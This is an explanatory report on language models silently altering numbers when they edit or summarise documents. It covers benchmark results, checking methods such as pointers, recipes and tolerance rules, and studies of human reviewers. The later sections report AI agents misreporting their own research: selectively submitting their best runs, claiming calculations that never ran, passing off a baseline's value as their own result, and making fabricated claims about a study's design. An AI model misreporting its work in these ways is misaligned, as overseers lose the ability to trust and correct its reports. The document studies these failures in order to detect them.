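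The structured records, which include the accounts, did worse than creative work, so structure didn't always protect a document. Laban and colleagues also list earnings statements among the domains where models struggled. These statements mix figures with commentary, so errors in either could cause a low score.

Laban and colleagues labelled the tasks by the skills they require, including numerical reasoning. Over 14,973 round trips, scores were significantly lower on tasks that involved splitting and merging, sorting items into classes or knowledge of a file format, and higher on tasks that involved string manipulation, references or adding context. Numerical reasoning was in neither group. The strongest of these correlations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores. They also labelled individual failures, with "mathematical error" as one of 11 labels, but reported only the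 combined totals for deletion and corruption.

The missing comparison would need little new work, because the recipe software already extracts each ingredient's name, quantity and unit. Researchers could count how many quantities and how many names changed after each round trip. Each quantity would be paired with a name from the same line, which is close to the like-for-like test that research on single summaries also lacks.

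### Do tools help?

Laban and colleagues also gave four models a simple set of tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python code. All four finished with lower scores, by about 6 points on average:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

This is surprising, because a program can move a payment from one file to another without the model retyping the amount. But GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%, and for most of the rest they wrote out the files themselves. With tools, the models also had to read two to five times as much text. The benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could complete alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

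The programmer Simon Willison disputed the result in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that reading a whole file and writing it out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step", and that commands for replacing or inserting a short piece of text are essential because they leave the rest of the file unchanged. He acknowledged that the models could have made such replacements in Python, but the tools didn't steer them towards doing so. His objection is convincing, but it only narrows the finding. The experiment still shows that these tools didn't help, though it doesn't show that tools can't help.

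The researchers accept part of this. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) calls the benchmark a stress test and says their tools don't represent commercial systems. It says such systems can limit the damage with checks and specialised software, but doesn't measure by how much.

Later experiments support Willison's point about small edits. *PatchWrite* (2026) confines each change to a few lines of a manuscript and keeps it only if the document still compiles and passes its checks. In a test on 24 short manuscripts, this always preserved the rest of the text, while the alternative never did. A script made the edits, so the test doesn't measure a real model's error rate. In *RevGuard* (2026), a model drafts a contract stating what an edit may change, and ordinary software enforces it. The contracts let through none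 of the faults the researchers planted, while a looser method of patching let through more than 100 per set of documents. Attempts to replace whole files safely rarely succeeded.

Long tasks remain difficult for agents even with better tools. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on documents in their original file formats and found that performance dropped substantially when a task had many dependent steps.

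Newer models probably do better than those in DELEGATE-52, where the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, models 16 months apart. But some newer models still change more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) asked models to fix bugs in programs. GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.3% of the time at a high reasoning setting, but made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. In a report, every sentence a model rewrites unnecessarily is another chance to miscopy the numbers in it.

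Small edits work well for correcting one figure or updating a paragraph, but they are less suited to splitting accounts by type of expense. That job moves every payment, so a rule against changing the rest of the file protects almost nothing.

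## How can a wrong number be prevented or caught?

A model can't miscopy a figure that it never writes. With insertion by reference, the model writes a pointer to a value, and ordinary software replaces the pointer with the value itself. To report the invented firm's revenue, the model might write:

```
Revenue reached ${{ revenue_2024 }} million in 2024.
```

The software looks up the cell and prints "Revenue reached $1,348.2 million in 2024." The model only has to name the right cell.

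### How well pointers work

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues tested this method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models described 20 basketball games from the RotoWire dataset, and three of the researchers judged whether each pointer fitted its sentence. About 99.8% of GPT-3.5's pointers and 99.5% of GPT-4's were right. At 99.5%, a summary with forty pointers would have just over an 80% chance of containing no wrong ones, if errors were independent.

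The researchers also tried adding the links afterwards, by searching ordinary text for each value in the data. Only 35% to 46% of those links were right. Many players in a game have the same number of rebounds, so a matching value doesn't identify the cell the number came from.

Pointers caused some problems. In up to 4% of the basketball summaries, at least one pointer named a field that didn't exist, and the software printed "undefined", which looks bad but is an error readers can see. On 32 questions about companies, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66% when it had to use pointers, while GPT-4's fell only from 94% to 88%. Current models write code far better than either, so the drop is probably smaller now.

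Pointers should also stop a model from replacing a surprising value with one it remembers, but they made little difference when Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this with obituaries of 167 famous scientists, some with altered facts. With pointers, 71.8% of questions could be answered correctly from the finished text, compared with 69.1% without. When the prompt included two examples, the scores were 78.6% with pointers and 79.3% without. However, the measure also penalised facts the obituary left out, which could hide a small improvement.

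Several errors remain possible even if the software works perfectly:

| What the model writes | What the reader sees | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `Revenue reached ${{ revenue_2023 }} million in 2024.` | Revenue reached $1,284.6 million in 2024. | Wrong pointer |
| `Revenue reached ${{ revenue_2024 }} in 2024.` | Revenue reached $1,348.2 in 2024. | Missing scale |
| `Revenue fell to ${{ revenue_2024 }} million in 2024.` | Revenue fell to $1,348.2 million in 2024. | True number, false sentence |

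Storing the unit and scale with the value would fix the missing scale, because the software would then print "$1,348.2 million" as a whole. The false sentence is harder to prevent because the word "fell" comes from the model and isn't controlled by a pointer.

A less strict method lets the model type the number but checks it before the reader sees it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes this for systems that draw on official statistics. Each value in the database has an identifier, and the model puts its number inside a tag containing that identifier. The display software compares the tagged number with the database value and adds a mark if they match or a warning if they don't. It leaves untagged numbers unmarked. The model can't fake the mark, because the software ignores any tick or "verified" label in the text.

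Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a value in the data under the chosen rule. The proof doesn't cover the meaning of the sentence. If the model tags 1,284.6 as the 2023 revenue but writes "in 2024" after it, the number still gets the mark, even though the sentence is wrong. The method also depends on the model to add the tags, and it doesn't yet cover calculated values such as growth rates. The paper includes a working demonstration but no error rates.

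### When do two numbers match?

Any such check needs a rule for deciding whether two figures match. Requiring exact equality is too strict, because it treats correct rounding as an error and produces many false alarms. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database value for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%. The model rounded this to 5.69%, and the software displayed a warning.

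Zhang and colleagues needed a more flexible rule for FAITH, their test of masked numbers in annual reports. It compares two figures, such as "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion", in four steps:

1. **Normalise the scale.** Both figures become 1,230,000,000.
2. **Find each figure's precision.** This is the place of its last non-zero digit, which is the ten millions for both.
3. **Round both to the coarser precision and compare.** Each is 123 ten-millions, so they match.
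4. **Compare the units.** The rule treats "$", "USD" and "dollars" as the same unit, and the answer must include every unit in the original.

If the normalised values are $v_1$ and $v_2$ and their precisions are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the numbers match when

$$\text{round}\left(\frac{v_1}{p}\right) = \text{round}\left(\frac{v_2}{p}\right), \qquad p = \max(p_1, p_2)$$

The Composite Hallucination Index, which Katwe and colleagues published in September 2026, is much looser. It accepts a number that matches one in the source after normalisation, is within 5% of one, or can be derived from the source by arithmetic, and it has a separate rule for dates. The 5% allowance is meant to cover legitimate rounding, but it would also let a summary change $4.28 billion to $4.18 billion, a difference of 2.3%.

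Here is how three rules treat figures that a summary might give for revenue of $1,348.2 million:

| Figure in the summary | Same value | FAITH's rule | Within 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.3482 billion | Match | Match | Match |
| $1.3 billion | No match | Match | Match |
| $1.4 billion (rounded the wrong way) | No match | No match | Match |
| $1,384.2 million (digits transposed) | No match | No match | Match |
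| $1,284.6 million (the 2023 figure) | No match | No match | Match |
| $1,348.2 (scale missing) | No match | No match | No match |
| $1 billion | No match | Match | No match |

The 5% rule accepts three of the four errors. FAITH's rule rejects all four, but it also accepts "$1 billion", which is correctly rounded and still too vague for most readers. A worse problem occurs when the true figure happens to be round. If the true revenue is exactly $1,000 million, the rule sets the precision to a billion, so it accepts an answer of $1,400 million, which rounds to one billion. A safer rule would take the precision only from the summary's figure, round the source to that many digits, and check whether the two agree.

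One of Solatorio's optional rules has a similar flaw. It rounds both the displayed number and the stored one to a fixed number of decimals. When it rounds to whole numbers, a stored growth rate of 5.7% correctly matches a displayed "6%", but it also wrongly matches "6.4%".

The Composite Hallucination Index has other weaknesses as a check on individual numbers. It uses the surrounding words only to choose between several numerical matches, so a real value attached to the wrong item can pass. A wrong number can also happen to match the result of arithmetic on the source's numbers. A source with 11 numbers has 55 pairs, and trying the sum, difference and both ratios of each pair would produce 220 more possible matches.

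The scoring formula seems unsound. It compares the numbers in the summary with those in both the source and a human-written reference summary. When all three contain the same numbers, the published formula gives a score of 0.503. When the summary's numbers match the reference but none appear in the source, the score is slightly higher, at 0.505. The formula can't produce a score above 0.65, yet one of the paper's examples has a score of 0.95. The scores barely correlated with human ratings of individual summaries (0.08).

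### Finding the right number to compare with

FAITH's rule compares one answer with one known value. The figures in a summary aren't already matched to known values, so a checker also has to work out which number in the source each figure refers to. Searching for a match anywhere in the source catches very few wrong numbers.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, measured this on scientific papers by shifting every decimal number in a paper and having software look for supporting values in the paper's data. In 20 papers with ordinary tables, the software found support for 76% of the altered numbers and 86% of the real ones. In ten projects with far more data, it found support for 91% of the altered numbers and 95% of the real ones, because software can match almost any number when it has hundreds of thousands of stored values to search.

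Real errors can be even harder to find this way, because many wrong numbers are genuine values in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check for whether a value appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these.

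Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also uses the words around a number to identify the result it describes. It confirmed 85 claims, and human annotators agreed with 78, so a pass is good evidence that a number is right. But the checker confirmed only 23% of the claims it examined, and most of the others were traceable too, so a failure is poor evidence that a number is wrong. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct claims, but accepted about three times as many numbers from the wrong place.

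The model that writes a number can more easily identify its source. Nguyen and Bagci therefore have the writing agent add a recipe for each number, a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the original data. Software runs the recipe and checks whether the result rounds to the printed figure. The recipe has to read the data and can't simply contain the answer.

To test this, they took 300 numbers that Claude models had added or changed while revising papers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had written some of the numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited all 300. They agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were right. The rest were disputed or weren't factual claims. Recipes did far better than an earlier checker that looked for matching stored values:

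| Method | Wrong numbers caught (of 13) | Correct numbers flagged (of 193) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look for a matching stored value | 1 | 22 |
| Run the recipe | 12 | 24 |

The models that judged these numbers could have made mistakes, so two people recalculated 122 of them without seeing the models' verdicts. They found 16 errors, and the recipes caught 14 of them. For the other two, the recipe calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. One paper reported 14 data series when there were only 12, because its recipe counted two variants separately.

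Another model can catch some of these errors by reading the data and the text together. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the finished papers and caught 12 of the 16 errors. It raised 10 false alarms, while the recipes raised 27. The audit and the recipes missed different errors, so together they caught all 16. The audit's misses included a gain of −3.05% printed as −3.0%.

### Invented numbers in financial summaries

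Checks also differ in which numerical claims they can see. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort unsupported claims in financial summaries into three levels:

- **Overt:** an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A simple search for patterns of text can find these.
- **Covert but explicit:** a number without a currency, such as "growth of 11%". A checker has to compare it with the source.
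- **Covert and implicit:** a claim about quantities that contains no number, such as "maintained stable debt levels". A checker has to interpret the sentence.

They used these levels to test whether extra training on financial material makes a model more reliable. Starting from Mistral 7B, they trained one version on financial writing and another on a mixture that added financial questions and arithmetic. A third version had as many examples as the mixture but only financial writing. Each model summarised 240 texts, and the shares of summaries with unsupported claims were:

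| Training | Overt | Covert but explicit | Covert and implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial writing, 1,000 examples | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial writing, 3,500 examples | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Mixture with arithmetic, 3,500 examples | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The original model had an overt rate of 5.4%. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the mixture, but its text and table give 90.8%. Arithmetic practice didn't teach the model when to leave a number out. But the comparison between the two larger training sets probably exaggerates the harm, because the model trained only on writing often repeated the same sentence and so had fewer chances to invent anything.

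The trained models inserted the same figures into summaries of unrelated texts, including "USD 3.3 billion" and an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million". Such figures recurred in up to 37% to 50% of outputs. When a text contained no absolute amounts, the trained models still supplied one 90% to 100% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the original model.

These numbers are fabricated rather than miscopied, and searching the source would easily catch most of them. The experiment shows that a model can gain a professional style and stop leaving out information it doesn't have. It covers only one small model and inexpensive training on partly synthetic examples, so the result may not hold for all financial models.

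### Models as checkers

Only a system that interprets language can check whether debt was "stable", and the obvious candidate is another language model. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested how well models notice altered numbers. They took claims that fact-checkers had rated true, along with the evidence, and changed the numbers so that the claims became false. The models then had to judge each claim. With no examples in the prompt, the results for five of them were:

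| Model | True claims accepted | Random wrong numbers rejected | Wrong numbers in words rejected | Flipped signs rejected | Hidden digits rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 96.7% | 83.6% | 54.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% | 47.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 91.1% | 68.5% | 62.8% | 10.8% |
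| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 78.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 11.3% |

The paper's headline result is that accuracy dropped by as much as 62% in leading commercial models, and its tables contain some larger drops. But the largest come from claims in which number signs hid the digits, as in "######" for 100,000. Aarnes and Setty counted these claims as false, while the models often treated the signs as a blank to fill in, which is different from failing to notice a wrong number. The second-largest drops come from changes such as 4% to −4%, which Aarnes and Setty tested on only 51 true claims.

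The models caught most of the plain substitutions, which are closer to silent alterations. But a random number of the same length is usually far from the original, so a smaller change, such as 1,348.2 to 1,384.2, is probably harder to spot.

False alarms look like the bigger problem. GPT-5 rejected almost a quarter of the unaltered true claims. Suppose a checker with GPT-5's error rates examined 1,000 numbers, of which 4% were wrong, about the share in the papers that Nguyen and Bagci audited. It would flag 36 of the 40 wrong numbers, but also about 229 of the 960 correct ones, so only about one warning in seven would be genuine. Checking a real summary against its source should give better results, because the checker has the complete source, while the evidence for public claims is often incomplete.

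Rounding made false alarms more common. When Aarnes and Setty rounded the numbers in true claims and added "about", Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 61% of them. A combined system could use a fixed rule for the rounding and have the model judge only whether the sentence fits the value.

A model may also detect an error but barely change its overall verdict. Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers and had three Claude models review them. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one wrong value, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. The models may have repeated some wrong numbers when summarising a paper without detecting the error, so the share of reviews that caught one could be lower. Either way, a high score from a model is poor evidence that a document's numbers are right.

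### Searching long documents

A report may be too long to process in a single check, so many systems first search for the passages relevant to a claim. They often use a text embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. If those lists don't capture quantities well, the search may return the wrong passage.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 of these models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" For each question, the model had to place the right answer (here, "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake") closer to the question than an otherwise identical sentence with a wrong number (here, 5%). Average accuracy was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

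Accuracy averaged 62% for decimals such as 0.8 but only 50% for four-digit whole numbers, with or without a comma. Most models did much better when the question asked for a figure above a threshold than for one below it, which would happen if they favoured larger numbers regardless of the question. An embedding model with extra training on finance did no better than the model it came from.

These questions suggest using embeddings only to find candidate passages and comparing the numbers with ordinary software. Because the questions require comparing a number with a threshold, they don't show that embeddings can't distinguish 1,348.2 from 1,384.2.

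*LongNovel* (2026) tests checkers on whole summaries of long passages. It contains 600 summaries of passages from novels, each passage about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Half the summaries are faulty. Some of the faults are errors that models made on their own. For the rest, models rewrote accurate human summaries to introduce eight types of error, including wrong numbers, wrong names and reversed causes. The checker scores each summary for consistency, and a low score counts as detecting a fault.

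This design could provide the comparison with prose errors that most research on wrong numbers lacks, because numerical and verbal errors occur in the same kind of summary. The benchmark's main measures combine all eight error types, so they can't show whether wrong numbers are easier or harder to catch. A separate detection rate for each type would show this if the planted errors were equally large and equally central to the plot.

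A checker may also find a contradiction within the source, such as commentary that describes falling sales and a table that shows a rise. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) turns this kind of conflict into a forecasting task in which written evidence supports one answer, a series of numbers supports the opposite, and only one is right. In some cases there is a clue, such as gaps in the numbers or a note that the text is corrupted, so a good model should change which evidence it relies on. For a faithful summary, however, the checker should report both versions, because choosing the more plausible one would hide the conflict.

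### Checking while the model writes

The timing of a check can matter as much as its accuracy. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 draft papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them. Every version of the experiment used the same drafts and errors, and only the check changed:

| Check | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 |
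| Available if the agent asks for it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by a stronger model at the end | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits with wrong numbers | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software prints each number from its recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

An optional check was almost useless for this model, even though its prompt explained the rules, but the same check removed every error when it ran automatically. The random refusals show that interruptions alone did not make the agent more careful. Sending a message after each edit worked as well as refusing the edit and took fewer than half as many turns.

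In the last row, the agent writes a pointer to a recipe, which extends insertion by reference to calculated values. This method removed every planted error with almost no extra work. The audit at the end did nearly as well, but it also led the agent to change 14 numbers that their recipes supported. Thirteen of these were in one paper, where the audit and the recipe counted different things.

The automatic check also worked when the prompt told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. In that test, 96 of the planted errors made those results look better, and the agent corrected all 96 without altering any recipe to fit a wrong number. A model that had learned in training to protect its results might behave differently.

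All the planted errors were in numbers that already had a correct recipe, which is the easiest case for this method. The recipe rules also led the agent to add fewer new numbers, 10 to 13 per paper instead of about 31. That may be a good trade for a scientific paper, but a summary could become less informative because the agent avoids figures tedious to justify.

Recipes and pointers both need data that software can read. If a report exists only as prose, the pointer could give a number's position in the text, and software could copy the characters from there.

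## What do unnoticed wrong numbers mean for human oversight?

When software can't check the numbers, a person reading the output is usually the last safeguard. Readers catch many wrong words without opening the source, because a misspelling looks wrong on the page and an incorrect "fell" may contradict the next sentence. A revenue figure with two digits transposed still looks plausible, so to find the error the reader has to open the source or compare the figure with another that depends on it, such as the growth rate.

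### The Xerox scanners

Comparisons like this exposed a well-known case of silent alteration that didn't involve language models. In July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that Xerox office scanners were changing numbers in the documents they copied. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, his account of the problem, describes a scanned building plan that listed one room's area as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed because such tables usually list costs in ascending order.

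To save space, the scanners cut each page into small images and stored only one copy of those that looked alike. When the software wrongly matched a 6 with an 8, it printed a sharp 8 in place of the 6, with no blur to warn the reader of the error.

Xerox confirmed that the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. One scanner made the same errors every time it scanned the plan, so comparing two of its scans wouldn't have revealed them. A language model can also repeat a wrong figure on every run, especially at a low temperature. Both of Kriesel's clues depended on the document's layout, and a single figure in a paragraph often has no such clue.

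### How many errors do people catch?

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation of the answer. The researchers told participants that a different AI had written the explanation, although the same model had written both the answer and the explanation.

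The paper gives each group's accuracy $a$ and the share of answers it accepted, $c$. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers caught, $d$, is

$$d = \frac{a - c + 0.3}{0.6}$$

The share of correct answers rejected follows in the same way:

| What participants could consult | Average time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
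| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, at 81% to 86%, but the groups treated wrong answers differently. People who read a model's explanation accepted nearly every answer. However, that model was instructed to justify the answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

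Most of the answers were places, technologies or recommendations. Only a few contained figures, and the paper doesn't report them separately. This gap is common. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers and found none that varied the type of content. These studies therefore can't show whether people check numbers more carefully than prose.

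The review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so they can't show whether people failed to suspect an error or suspected one but didn't check. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, although there is less evidence for them. A note that a model often takes figures from the wrong column might therefore help more than a general disclaimer.

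*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a harder test, in which reviewers had an hour to find errors that researchers had planted in a paper written by an AI agent. Four reviewers with the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, so three of them must have found none. Four others, who also had the saved research records and an AI assistant to search them, averaged 3.5. The groups were tiny, the errors weren't all numerical, and the test can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the assistant.

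### Trust in the machine

People can overlook an error even when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing suggested grades they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

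When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Every radiologist could see the image, so lack of access to the source doesn't explain the errors. The size of the effect may not carry over to checking numbers, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's should be and grading an image takes more judgment than comparing two figures.

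*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of the AI label alone. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers in the study were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

Surveys suggest that many people don't check at all. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted the output without checking. Health professionals in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* did better, reporting that they checked 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Some may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages.

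In the same survey, people who trusted the tools more checked less completely, while those who had previously encountered errors checked more completely. If encountering errors causes people to check more, unnoticed alterations make later ones easier to miss, because a person who never notices a wrong number has no experience that would prompt more checking.

### Errors that reach the public

Some AI errors get past review. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports a survey in which 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, boards or other outside audiences. The question covered errors of every kind, so the survey gives no separate rate for altered numbers.

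The number of publicly known cases is a poor guide to how often models alter numbers in medicine, finance, official statistics or news. A case becomes known only if someone checks the figure, notices the error and publicises it. Suppose models introduce 1,000 wrong numbers into published reports. If readers check 30% of them, catch 74% of those they check and publicise 1% of those they catch, the public will hear of about two. A short list of known cases could therefore reflect either a large problem or a small one.

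The most useful documented cases come from AI research, where some agents' working files are public, so anyone can compare a paper with the results it is based on.

### When models report their own research

AI agents now run experiments, analyse the results and write the papers. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. As this share grows, models write more of the figures that people use to judge AI's safety and progress.

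The wrong numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced came from the Into the Unknown benchmark, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A judge model inspected all 135 submissions, and only 21 passed its integrity test. Looking for the reasons, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the description of the work didn't match the code in 52% of the relevant checks, and that numbers couldn't be traced to recorded results in 38%. Submissions failed checks for results written directly into the code, an obvious form of cheating, only 1% of the time.

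Many of the mismatches were small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when there had been nine. Other numbers were unrelated to the result they supposedly described. An agent reported a multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum computing operation, but the only match in its files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

The 21 passes depend heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a different model and software setup, 12 passed instead of six.

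Checking only the main results can also mislead. The official judge made about 2.4 checks per paper on whether numbers were traceable, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed most of them. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker, which looks at far more numbers, could confirm only 14% of Opus's, compared with 76% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They suggest that Opus reported its headline figures correctly while many of its other numbers were hard to trace. They treat this as a hypothesis because their checker misses many correct numbers.

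Natural errors can also be large. In one paper that Nguyen and Bagci audited, an agent reported a difference of 48 percentage points when the data showed a difference of 48 episodes out of 200, which is 24 points. Nothing in the sentence would have alerted a reader, since 48 was the right number with the wrong unit.

Access to the underlying records makes such errors much easier to find. DiscoveryAgent's developers took 50 claims from one of its research reports and exaggerated the results in 25 of them. Another model then looked for the altered claims. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 0.965 with the research records and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the model must have missed most of the errors.

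Audits can miss a wrong number when records are disorganised, even if the correct number is in them. In a test on another system's files, a report gave a measure of data coverage as 58.7% when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six automated audits caught the error, because the summary file pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it.

### Miscopying or misreporting?

Readers can rarely tell from a finished paper why a number is wrong. One agent in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.9992 for its new method. In the agent's files, that value belonged to the baseline, the simpler method it was trying to beat. The paper would read the same whether the agent misread a row or deliberately chose the better-looking number.

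Different records could distinguish the possible explanations:

| What the agent did | Record that would reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| Copied a value from the wrong experiment | Result files that identify the experiment and measure |
| Reported the best of many attempts as if it were typical | A complete log of attempts, including discarded ones |
| Reported a calculation that it never ran | An execution log that the agent can't edit |
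| Found the right value, then wrote a more flattering one | A transcript of its work and a history of each edit |

There is evidence that the second and third happen. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe earlier research in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result, with little or no disclosure. The transcripts showed that the agents were aware of the practice. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched models' answers for statements that a computer had run a calculation. Two experts checked the suspicious statements against the execution records and confirmed ten cases in which the claimed run had not happened. The search looked only for certain wording, so it probably missed other cases.

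A missing value is weaker evidence. Six of the 53 unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample appeared nowhere in the agents' files, but some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others without saving them. The files alone were not enough to classify any of the six as fabricated.

The direction of many errors can also provide a clue. If honest slips are equally likely to help or hurt a result, the probability that at least nine out of ten help is

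$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%$$

Such a pattern would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove intent, because an agent that rechecks disappointing results more often than pleasing ones would also leave mostly flattering errors. Nguyen and Bagci found no sign of this in Claude Sonnet 5.5. When it revised papers without an automatic check, it left close to half of the planted errors that flattered the results and about 70% of the neutral ones. But the flattering errors were larger, which made them easier to notice.

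*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5, while helping with the paper, presented accurate tables along with three unsupported claims about the study's design. When the researcher challenged it, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." That admission is also generated text, and it reveals little about what caused the false claims. Correct numbers can also make the false prose around them seem more credible.

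Even with complete records, tracing a number to its source shows only that the files agree with each other, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out. An agent that fabricated the data and the paper consistently would pass this check, so someone other than the agent needs to control at least the execution log.

### What checking costs

Suppose a report contains 500 numbers, of which 4% are wrong, about the rate in the papers that Nguyen and Bagci audited. That makes 20 wrong numbers and 480 correct ones. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour works at the speed and accuracy of the participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment:

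| Method | Time | Cost | Wrong numbers caught | Correct numbers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check all 500 against the full document | 6.4 hours | $382 | 15 | 44 |
| Check all 500 against relevant paragraphs | 4.6 hours | $275 | 16 | 76 |
| Check all 500 with a model's explanation | 3.5 hours | $212 | 8 | 9 |
| Check a random 50 against the full document | 38 minutes | $38 | 1 or 2 | 4 |

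Even the full check leaves about five wrong numbers in the report, and the reviewer must recheck the 44 correct numbers rejected by mistake. The real figures could be better or worse. Comparing a number with a table cell is quicker than judging a summary of an article's findings, but recalculating a growth rate takes longer. People may also become less alert when only one item in 25 is wrong instead of nearly one in three.

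The sample costs a tenth as much, but it serves a different purpose. It can show that a report is unreliable, but it can't correct the numbers outside the sample. If a share $r$ of the numbers is wrong and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of the wrong ones, the probability of finding at least one error in a sample of $n$ is roughly

$$1 - (1 - rd)^n$$

If 4% of a report's numbers are wrong and a checker catches 74% of the wrong numbers they examine, then checking a random sample of 50 gives a 78% chance of finding at least one error. An organisation that orders a full check whenever the checker finds an error will usually identify a report this bad.

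Sampling is much less useful when errors are rare. If only one of the 500 numbers is wrong, the sample has a 10% chance of including it and the reviewer has about a 7% chance of catching it. Even if the reviewer finds no errors in the sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 8%, or 40 wrong numbers. A sensible compromise is to check every number that affects a decision and a random sample of the rest.

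### Who has to check?

Official guidance generally makes a person responsible for catching the errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that the rules for AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations, rely on verification by the clinician as the central safeguard. Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters a patient's record. Australian guidance makes clinicians responsible for the quality and accuracy of the summaries, and a separate Australian document requires them to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". The documents differ on what verification means and which errors it should detect.

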